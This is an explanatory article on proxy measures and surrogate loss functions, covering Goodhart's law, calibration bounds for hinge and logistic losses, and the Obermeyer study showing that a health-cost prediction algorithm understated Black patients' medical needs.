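# Surrogate loss functions and proxy measures for goals that cannot be measured

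## What proxies and loss functions are

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they care about but cannot measure, or can measure only late or at great expense. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and doctors use laboratory values as a proxy for health. In machine learning, the same substitution happens in the loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a program's answers are. Training makes that score as small as possible. Strictly, a surrogate loss is an easy-to-minimise formula that replaces one that is hard to minimise. Many writers also use the term for any loss built on a proxy.

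A university that wants able students cannot measure ability directly, so its admissions office ranks applicants by their grades and admits from the top. Since 2010, British universities have made growing use of the A*, the highest grade in the A-level school-leaving examinations. *The role of the A* grade at A-level* records a worry that the grade may not always separate students who are conscientious and good at modular examinations from those with a real talent for the subject.

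A health system might want to give extra care to the patients who will be sickest next year. It cannot observe future sickness, so it uses software to predict each patient's medical costs and enrols the patients with the highest predictions. Mullainathan's *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* describes such a programme and its weakness, which is that people with poorer access to care cost less than equally ill people with better access.

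### From the goal to the action

V stands for the goal and M for the proxy. Each option open to the decision-maker (an applicant, a patient, a way of teaching) has a value of V that nobody can observe and a value of M that can be observed. Optimisation means searching for the option that maximises or minimises a chosen quantity. Both cases involve the same several steps between wanting V and acting on M.

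| Step | University | Health system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (V) | Ability | Need for care |
| Measure (M) | Attainment in school subjects | Cost of care |
| Label | Grades on the applicant's record | Total of next year's paid claims |
| Loss function | None written down; in effect, a penalty for preferring a lower grade to a higher one | The gap between predicted and recorded cost, perhaps squared |
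| Optimiser | The admissions office | The training algorithm, then the managers who use its scores |
| Action | Admit the top of the list | Enrol the top of the list |

A proxy can go wrong before anyone measures anything, because the goal itself may be unclear. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists what people want from education: a satisfying life, fitness for the future job market, curiosity, and informed citizens. These outcomes are years away and often conflict, and the people who set priorities for schools seldom discuss them. If a committee cannot agree on the goal V, no measure M will track it. Even when the goal is clear, people tend to choose measures that are cheap to collect and easy to explain. Manheim's example is fat intake, which nutritionists once treated as simply bad. The kind of fat turned out to matter, since trans fats are harmful while polyunsaturated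 fats seem to be beneficial.

A label is the recorded outcome that a prediction algorithm learns to predict. It may come from a billing system or a teacher with sixty scripts to mark, so it can differ from the measure it is meant to record. Random errors mostly add noise, which enough data averages out. Label bias, a systematic gap between the label and the goal, is worse because the records understate V for one kind of person and overstate it for another, and more data of the same sort doesn't correct this. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, use examples from health care to show that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up. They also find this mechanism harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. The usual test compares an algorithm's predictions with the label, so an algorithm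 can pass perfectly even when the label is wrong.

Even when each link in a chain of proxies is fairly strong, the two ends can be correlated weakly or not at all. Suppose that V and the measure have a correlation of 0.7 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), as do the measure and the label. If the errors at the two links are unrelated, V and the label have a correlation of 0.49. If the errors are related, the correlation could be anywhere from just below zero to 1. Manheim's example is that tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, yet tall people tend to be less well coordinated.

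Next comes the loss function. It takes a prediction and a label and returns a number, larger for a worse miss. Training adjusts the program's internal settings, written θ, to minimise the average loss over the n cases on record:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about case i, f(xᵢ; θ) is the program's prediction, yᵢ is the label and L is the loss. The formula does not include V.

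The choice of L can change which patients rank highest. For example, five patients with one medical profile might include four who cost $1,000 each and one who costs $16,000, while five patients with another profile cost $3,000 each. Under squared error, the best single prediction for a group is its mean, so a well-trained program predicts $4,000 for the first profile and $3,000 for the second. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which gives $1,000 and $3,000 and reverses the order. Neither ranking is a mistake, because managers who want to prevent rare disasters need a different loss from managers who want to help the typical patient. They cannot determine from the data which of these goals the health system should serve.

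The average also covers only past cases, but the predictions are for new ones. A textbook chapter, *Optimization and Deep Learning*, plots the error on the training data alongside the error expected across all cases, and the two curves reach their lowest points in different places.

The optimiser is whoever or whatever does the searching, and how hard it searches matters. An admissions tutor who glances at grades among other things puts little pressure on them. A university that admits strictly by rank from fifty thousand applicants puts much more pressure on them, and a training algorithm can try an enormous number of small adjustments. A harder search is more likely to find options where M is high for reasons unrelated to V. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the size of this problem depends on how much power someone directs at the proxy.

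The last step is the action, which is typically to select everyone whose M is at least some cut-off c. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of who will be most ill can lead to a poor decision, because the programme may not help those patients most. A patient whose illness no extra care can relieve might rank at the top for illness and near the bottom for benefit. Actions also change the thing measured. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that the number of questions will count towards the grade. The students then ask questions to raise their grades, and these questions are likely to get in the way of learning.

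### Two reasons for using a surrogate

Engineers often use a surrogate when they can measure the target but find it awkward to compute with. Suppose a program sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", and doctors have already established the right answer for each. The obvious loss is the number of mistakes, called zero-one loss because a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0. But a small change to the program's settings usually changes none of its answers, so the training algorithm can't use the count to work out how to adjust them. Nobody has a fast general method for minimising the count exactly, even for simple programs that separate the two classes with a straight line. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth surrogate, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the right answer. If that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the number of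 mistakes stays the same but the smooth loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, so the training algorithm can use it to adjust the settings. Engineers can then check whether the surrogate worked by counting the program's mistakes on fresh X-rays.

No one can measure ability or need, or at least not in time for the measurement to be useful. An admissions office, for example, cannot count how often it admitted the wrong student, because no one has a list of the right ones. When a surrogate stands in for a goal like this, a test on fresh data shows only how well the program predicts the surrogate, M.

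Many real systems make both substitutions. A program that predicts which pupils will fail a final examination uses a smooth loss in place of a count of wrong predictions, and the examination in place of learning. Mathematicians can prove theorems about the gap between the smooth loss and the count, but those theorems don't show how well the examination measures learning. The shared word "surrogate" makes it easy to think they apply to both substitutions.

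### Where the warnings came from

Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, described this problem in reward systems in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975). Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but award promotions for publications. One cause he named was a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to reward what they can count. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks foolish given the official goal may sensibly serve an unofficial one. This objection is fair and applies well beyond Kerr's cases, because one has to know that V really was the goal before concluding that M has failed as a proxy for it.

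In the same year Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, spoke about central banks and inflation at a conference in Sydney. The banks could not set inflation directly, so each had targeted a measure of the money supply that had moved closely with national income in the past. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control, which is the original form of Goodhart's law.

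Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law does not concern flukes. A regularity may be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. Some of what Goodhart saw may still have been a fluke. The banks had picked the series that had looked most stable until then, and the best-looking of several noisy relationships usually looks worse in later data, whether or not anyone relies on it. The early 1970s also brought an oil shock and a property crash. In a retrospective entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his remark as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation".

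Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, put forward a more pessimistic version in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, after earlier formulations that date back to 1969. He argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the process it is meant to monitor. He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his better examples is Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently no political decision had depended on the census.

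Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching that aims at general competence. But when test scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, "they both lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the education itself.

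The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, as a sharper version of a line by Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

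This is a good slogan, but it is too strong if taken literally. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) collect cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology under the name "proxy failure", and observe that the failure is often only partial. A measure can get worse when it is optimized and still be better than the available alternatives.

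The slogan also covers failures with different causes, since Campbell's contractors were cheating and Goodhart's central bankers were not. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the cases by mechanism. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy when the proxy is optimised. This excludes a proxy that was biased before anyone optimised it, such as medical cost in place of medical need. They distinguish four kinds of effect, which often occur together. In a regressional effect, picking the cases with the highest M also favours cases whose measurement errors raised M, so V is on average lower than one would expect from M. In an extremal effect, optimisation pushes M into a range where the relationship that held in ordinary cases no longer holds. In a causal effect, the person who relies on the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its connection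 with the goal, as a head teacher would by raising the marks in the register. In an adversarial effect, other people with their own goals respond to the proxy in a way that breaks the connection.

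## When a surrogate loss has a guarantee

Engineers who replace a count of mistakes with a smoother formula can prove a limit on how much accuracy they might lose. Suppose a hospital wants software to flag patients with a high need for care and, for now, that doctors have assessed every patient in the training records, so the labels are right. Write y = +1 for a patient with high need and y = −1 for anyone else. The software gives each patient a score s and flags those whose score is above zero. The product z = y·s is called the margin. It is positive when the software is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value grows as the score moves away from zero.

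Here are three ways to turn the margin into a loss:

- 0-1 loss: 1 if z ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise
- Hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z)
- Logistic loss: log₂(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic loss is the negative logarithm from the X-ray example, with the score s standing for a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the patient has high need. Using base 2 makes it equal 1 at the cut-off. For a patient who really has high need, the losses are:

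| Score | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 3.07 |

If an adjustment raises the last patient's score from −2 to −1, the 0-1 loss stays at 1, but the hinge loss falls from 3 to 2 and the logistic loss from 3.07 to 1.89. Both surrogates are also convex, meaning that their curves never bend downwards. If the score is a weighted sum of facts about the patient, the average loss therefore has no local minimum higher than the overall minimum, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will approach that minimum. Minimising the 0-1 loss over the same weighted sums is NP-hard in general (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012, *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*), so most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists.

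But the surrogates don't weigh all mistakes equally, as a count of mistakes does. Under the hinge loss, one mistake with a margin of −2 adds as much loss as six correct answers with margins of 0.5. A program might lower its surrogate loss while making more mistakes, and we need a theorem to show when this can't happen.

### What calibration guarantees

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe found the condition in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). Among patients with identical records, a share η have the label +1. The program has to give them all the same score s, so their average loss is ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s), where φ is the surrogate. The answer with fewer mistakes is "yes" if η is above one half and "no" if it is below. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, any score on the wrong side of zero leaves the average loss strictly above its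 lowest possible value.

A convex loss has the guarantee if and only if its curve has a single, negative slope at z = 0. The hinge and logistic losses meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues also give a convex loss that doesn't, which equals e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0. This loss decreases everywhere but has a corner at zero, so the best score is exactly 0 for every type of patient with η between one third and two thirds. A program that minimises it can't distinguish a 40% chance of high need from a 60% chance.

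Their main theorem turns calibration into a bound. Let R(f) be the error rate of a rule f, and R* the lowest error rate that any rule could reach with the same information. R* is usually above zero, because patients with identical records can have different labels. Let R_φ(f) and R_φ* be the same quantities for the surrogate loss. Then

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

for every rule and every population, where ψ is a function that depends only on the surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, pushing its excess loss (the right-hand side) to zero also pushes the excess error rate to zero. No larger ψ would hold for every population.

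For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error rate is never larger than the excess hinge loss. A program within 0.01 of the lowest possible hinge loss makes at most one avoidable mistake per hundred patients. The guarantee for the logistic loss is weaker. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives it as

R(f) − R* ≤ √2 · √(R_φ(f) − R_φ*)

so an excess of 0.01 allows up to 14 avoidable mistakes per hundred. To get the bound down to one, the engineers would have to bring the excess logistic loss down to 0.00005.

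The difference comes from how steeply each loss penalizes a wrong answer in a close case. Suppose η is 0.4. "No" is wrong for 40% of these patients and "yes" for 60%, so choosing "yes" adds 0.2 mistakes per patient. The average hinge loss is 0.8 at its best score, −1, and 1 at the cut-off, which is also a gap of 0.2. The average logistic loss is 0.971 at its best score, −0.41, and 1 at the cut-off, a gap of only 0.029. A program can therefore be close to optimal on logistic loss and still be on the wrong side of the cut-off. The theorem's proof averages gaps like these over all types of patient.

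These are worst cases. Zhong shows that the logistic bound also becomes proportional if η is at least some fixed distance from one half for every type of patient and the program is already close enough to the minimum. The hinge loss has a corner at z = 1, which slows training. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) avoids this with losses that are straight between −1 and 1 and curve smoothly outside that range. These losses have no corners and keep the proportional bound.

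### When the program can't use every rule

The 2006 theorem compares the rule a program learns with the best of all possible rules. Real programs choose from a smaller family of rules, such as weighted sums of a few facts, and minimizing a calibrated loss can then select a rule that makes far more errors than the best one in that family.

Ben-David and colleagues show this with four groups of cases on a line. Suppose the program sees a single reading x for each patient. High-need patients at x = 0.05 make up 45% of the population, and low-need patients at x = −0.05 another 45%. The remaining 10% are outliers, split equally between high-need patients at x = −1 and low-need patients at x = 1. The rule "flag anyone above zero" is wrong only for the outliers, a 10% error rate. But if the score has to be a multiple of x, any positive multiple adds more loss on the outliers than it removes on the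 main groups, whose readings are close to zero. Minimising any calibrated convex loss therefore produces a negative multiple, which classifies only the outliers correctly, a 90% error rate. With smaller outlying groups and main groups even closer to zero, the error rate can come as near to 100% as one likes.

The damage is limited if some rule in the family classifies most patients correctly by a clear distance. Suppose the readings are scaled to lie within 1 of zero, and a straight-line rule classifies 98% of patients correctly, each by a distance of at least 0.25. By Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the hinge-loss program's error rate is then below 10%. They also prove that no other convex loss improves on the hinge loss's guarantee by more than a factor of about two.

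Later theorists wrote bounds for the family of rules that the engineers use. Zhong's thesis develops these "H-consistency bounds", where H is the family. They compare the program with the best rule in H, but include an extra term called the minimisability gap. This is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single rule from H can reach and the lowest average loss if H could supply a different rule for each patient. In the four-group example, the best single line has an average hinge loss of 0.945 and separate rules would have a loss of zero, so the gap is 0.945. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 94.5%, which is too weak to be useful. Zhong writes that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the gap, because the family and the unknown population determine it.

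Sometimes the restriction comes from law or policy. For example, a lender may have to promise that a better credit record never turns an approval into a refusal. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, work through a case with three levels of a variable, where the best answers without a restriction are "yes", "no" and "yes". A restriction like the lender's forbids this pattern, and the best permitted answers are "no", "no" and "yes". Minimising the hinge loss finds them, but minimising the exponential loss, e^(−z), gives "yes" to everyone, although that loss is calibrated too. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that only hinge losses reliably find the best permitted rule when the restriction concerns which groups may get a "yes". If the scores must also lie on a straight line, even the hinge loss can fail.

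Large flexible models come closer to meeting the assumption of the 2006 theorem, but its guarantee still covers only the error rate. A hospital with fifty places needs the program to rank the neediest patients first. A low error rate doesn't ensure this, because it doesn't depend on the order of patients on the same side of the cut-off. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) finds that a model can have near-optimal accuracy and still rank cases very poorly, although near-optimal ranking does carry over to accuracy.

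### When the label is not the goal

So far we have accepted the doctors' assessments without question. In the theorem, y is whatever label the records contain, so the bound holds for any population of labels, including labels for the wrong thing.

Suppose the hospital has no assessments and its engineers use high cost as the label, as in the health programme Mullainathan described. One type of patient has a 60% chance of high need but only a 40% chance of high cost, perhaps because many of them live far from a clinic. The best score for this type is −1 under the hinge loss and −0.41 under the logistic loss. Both scores are negative, so the programme turns these patients away. Sixty of every hundred have high need, but the decisions are still optimal by the theorem's standard.

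More data makes this outcome more certain. With ten records of this type, there is about a one in six chance that six or more show high cost, in which case the program would output "yes" and be right about most of the patients. With a thousand records, a high-cost majority almost never occurs.

A biased label changes the answer only when the chance of high need and the chance of high cost fall on opposite sides of one half. If the chances were 90% and 60%, the label would understate need by even more, but the program's answer would still be "yes". Managers could also lower the cut-off. Minimising the logistic loss would help them do so, because the resulting score can be converted into an estimated chance of high cost. The best hinge score can't be converted this way, since it is −1 whether that chance is 40% or 4%. But to pick the right cut-off, managers would need some information about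 need that the cost records don't contain.

To separate the two kinds of error, let R_V(f) be the share of patients for whom the program is wrong about need, the goal, and R_M(f) the share for whom it is wrong about cost, the proxy. R_M* is the lowest possible error rate on cost. Then

R_V(f) = R_M* + [R_M(f) − R_M*] + [R_V(f) − R_M(f)]

For the type of patient with a 60% chance of high need, this gives:

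| Program's answer | Wrong about need | Lowest possible error on cost | Excess error on cost | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 60% | 40% | 0 points | +20 points |
| "Yes" | 40% | 40% | +20 points | −20 points |

Calibration theory bounds the excess error on cost, the computational part of the problem, but doesn't apply to the proxy error, the last term. Judged by error on cost, "yes" is the worse answer by twenty points, although it is wrong about fewer patients' needs. The size of the proxy error, whether positive or negative, is at most the share of patients whose cost label disagrees with their need. Estimating that share requires assessing the need of a sample of patients.

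### Does training add further gaps?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticise the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their name for the belief that a trained model minimises the loss its developers chose. They argue that the model almost surely misses this objective, even when the label is right, because its excess loss has three parts that are all above zero in practice. Approximation error arises because the model's family may not contain the best rule, estimation error because the training records are a limited sample, and optimisation error because the training algorithm stops short of the minimum. They add that no bound on this excess loss carries over to the developer's true goal.

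The point about the true goal is correct, and the patients with a 60% chance of high need are an example. Maier and colleagues also state that none of the three errors can be negative, but optimisation error can be. It compares the model with the one that best fits the training records, and the best-fitting model often does worse on new cases. This is why engineers sometimes stop training early. The three errors also don't always add to the proxy error. In the ten-record example, estimation error sometimes cancelled it.

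A gap that must exist may still be tiny. More data, larger models and longer training can reduce the training errors, but they don't correct biased labels.

Maier and colleagues recommend a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They cite mathematical work on what happens when someone selects ever more extreme values of a proxy. The proxy stays useful in some of the cases studied, but in others further optimisation leads to worse results on the goal. The outcome depends largely on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the gap between the proxy and the goal. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI because human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves out.

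This is a reasonable worry, but the argument doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one. The mathematicians proved their results for particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues accept that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a given system, which is a reason for caution. One of their proposed limits, restricting what the model can represent, also has a drawback they don't discuss. It moves the model further from the conditions of the 2006 theorem and closer to the four-group example, where a calibrated loss led to the wrong answer for 90% of patients even though every label was right.

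## Predicting health costs in place of health needs

The hospital in the last section was imaginary, but real hospitals have used the same label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that health systems across the United States use to choose patients for extra care. Outside researchers can usually see only such a program's scores. Obermeyer's team also had the inputs, the label and the patients' medical records, so they could check the proxy against a fairly direct measure of the goal.

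### The programme and its scores

High-risk care management programs give patients with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope of catching problems before they become emergencies. This is expensive, so a health system has to choose whom to enrol. Estimating how much each patient would gain is hard, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain most. To find those patients, they use a model trained to predict each patient's total medical spending over the next year. Cost is therefore a proxy for need, which is itself a proxy for benefit. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

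The software used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. At the academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received some background from the patient's records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

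The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and contained 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White and gave no other race. For each score, Obermeyer and colleagues measured the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict, mainly by counting active chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 of these conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier clinical research suggests that differences of this size go with differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. The measurements are a useful check because diagnosis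 counts, like costs, miss illness in patients who never see a doctor. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in illness is wider than one condition.

To measure how the gap affected enrolment, Obermeyer's team simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients automatically put forward for enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the gap better than it predicts the effect of an improved programme, because the swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no programme can know in advance, and never replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker White one.

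### Right about cost, wrong about health

A common test of a risk score is whether it is calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average later outcome in every group. (This differs from the classification calibration in the last section, which is about the shape of a loss function.) By this test, with cost as the outcome, the program was close to fair. Black patients with the median score averaged $5,147 in costs the following year, and White patients averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

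If R is the score, M the cost and V the amount of illness, the study found roughly

E[M | R, Black] = E[M | R, White], but E[V | R, Black] > E[V | R, White]

Black patients have lower health costs than equally ill White patients. The average difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions.

If each chronic condition adds about $1,800 to a patient's yearly bill, and Black patients cost about $1,800 less than White patients with the same number of conditions, then a Black patient with five conditions costs about as much as a White patient with four. Even a perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score, so improving its accuracy won't separate them. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't help either, because the difference is in the costs the model is trained to predict.

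A manager looking at average bills would probably not have suspected any of this, because Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than White patients overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they were also much sicker, with 58% more active conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2).

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of cause. Poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic, take time off work or arrange child care, and Black patients are more often poor. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had less spending on surgery and specialists, and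 more on emergency visits and dialysis.

The study can't show how much of the $1,801 each cause accounts for. This hardly matters for someone choosing a label, because anything that keeps people from care they need will make cost understate their need. Obermeyer (2024) accordingly extended the finding to poorer, rural and less-educated patients in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, though the 2019 study measured only the gap between Black and White patients.

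### Three labels for the same patients

To test whether another label would have done better, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They trained each program on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and what percentage of those patients were Black.

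| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program did best on the outcome it had learned to predict, but none did badly on the other two. The proportion of Black patients in the top group almost doubled between the first row and the last, so a developer who compared the programs on accuracy alone might underestimate how much the choice of label matters. The 26.7% is a more realistic guide than the simulated 46.5% to what changing the label can achieve, because the program that produced it had to work from the previous year's records, like any other.

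The number of chronic conditions a patient has is still a proxy for health needs. It depends on who gets a diagnosis, and it counts a mild case the same as a severe one. Where insurers pay more for patients with more recorded diagnoses, hospitals also have a reason to record more.

### How much the doctors corrected

Optum, which sells the program as Impact Pro, called the study's conclusion "misleading" in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It said the cost model was only one of several things that hospitals should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. Doctors who know their patients could pick out the ones who are sicker than their bills suggest.

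The hospital's enrolment records allow a rough test of this defence. Patients enrolled in 1.3% of the yearly records, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with two hypothetical rules that enrolled the same number of patients at each level of the score. The group would have been 18.3% Black if patients were picked at random within each level, and 26.9% Black if those with the most predicted chronic conditions were picked.

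So the doctors moved the share about a tenth of the way from the random rule to the rule based on health. Obermeyer and colleagues read this as a small correction, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so chance alone could easily have produced it. Enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, on continuous insurance and on living outside a nursing home. The patients who enrolled had only 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have raised this to 7.6%.

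### Predicting who goes to the doctor

A label that doesn't involve money can have the same fault. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had already found it in a program that used medical records to predict strokes. As Thomas (2019) explains in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, several of the strongest predictors made no sense as risk factors for stroke, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. These all turn up in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

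A stroke happens when part of the brain loses its supply of oxygen, but the label was a billing code. For the code to appear, the patient has to seek care and get the right tests, and a doctor has to make the diagnosis. The chance of a recorded stroke is therefore a product of two chances:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(record | stroke)

Suppose two groups of people each have a 2% risk of stroke. If medical records capture 90% of strokes in frequent users of health care but only 50% in infrequent users, the recorded risks are 1.8% and 1.0%. A program that learns from these records will rate the frequent users at nearly twice the risk, and new records will appear to confirm this. If doctors use the scores to decide whom to test, they will test the frequent users more and find more of their strokes.

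Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that health records mismeasure the inputs as well as the outcome. An empty record can belong to a healthy person or to a sick one who stays away from doctors, and the program cannot distinguish the two.

Other fields use similar labels. Arrest records depend on where police look for crime as well as on who commits it, and supervisors' ratings depend on the supervisor as well as on the employee's work. Obermeyer's testimony gives insurance claims as another example. If staff have wrongly refused claims from some groups of patients, a program trained on those decisions will keep refusing them.

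### The case for predicting cost

Optum's more basic defence was that the model was supposed to predict cost and did so very well. Government Technology reports that many hospitals had signed contracts under which insurers pass on to them some of the financial risk of their patients' care. These hospitals had a reason to want such a model, because they needed to know which patients would be expensive to treat.

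Obermeyer and colleagues accept much of this. They call cost a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. It was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Boettger and Greer's point about organisations with two goals also applies here.

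But total cost is a poor label even for a hospital that cares only about money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management prevents some of the crises that lead to catastrophic bills but increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient due for an expensive planned operation may rank near the top for total cost even though the nurses can prevent little of that cost. The program trained on avoidable cost selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the one trained on total cost, and its top group had about 50% more Black patients. So in this case, changing the label was in both the hospital's financial interest and the interest of the underserved patients.

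Neither program shows which emergencies a nurse could have prevented. To learn that, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, and none of the three labels includes such a comparison. The experiments show that the choice of label changes who gets help and that total cost is a poor measure of illness, but they don't show which label would improve health the most or save the most money.

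The seller's name for the score also matters. If a hospital openly decides to enrol its most expensive patients, its doctors and patients can argue about the decision. They can't easily do so if they believe the score measures illness. Obermeyer told the Senate that developers of many cost predictors still described them as predicting "health risks" or "health needs".

### What the company and the regulators did

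Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

To reduce the bias, the two sides then changed the label from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label and the test both partly measured health. But such a large reduction, with nothing else changed, is good evidence that most of the bias came from the label.

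What reached the hospitals is much less clear. The 2019 paper describes an unpaid collaboration to put a better label into a future version, and Optum did not say at the time whether it would adopt the change. In 2024 Obermeyer testified that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He has some stake in the matter because he co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms, though it offers that service free. Optum was probably not the only seller with the problem. In PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, Mullainathan calls it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have it.

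Soon after the study appeared, the heads of New York's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, telling it either to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. FOX 5 NY reported the demand in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Federal oversight took longer. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing for which Obermeyer wrote his testimony, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden complained that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not really oversee such systems.

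Three months later, in May 2024, HHS published a rule on them in the Federal Register. As of February 2026, it was in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The rule forbids health care providers and other organisations it covers to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds, through the tools they use to make decisions about care. They also have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and then to deal with the risk of discrimination. The law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists risk scores for individual patients among the tools covered, so a hospital that used a score trained on costs to choose patients for extra care would probably have to comply.

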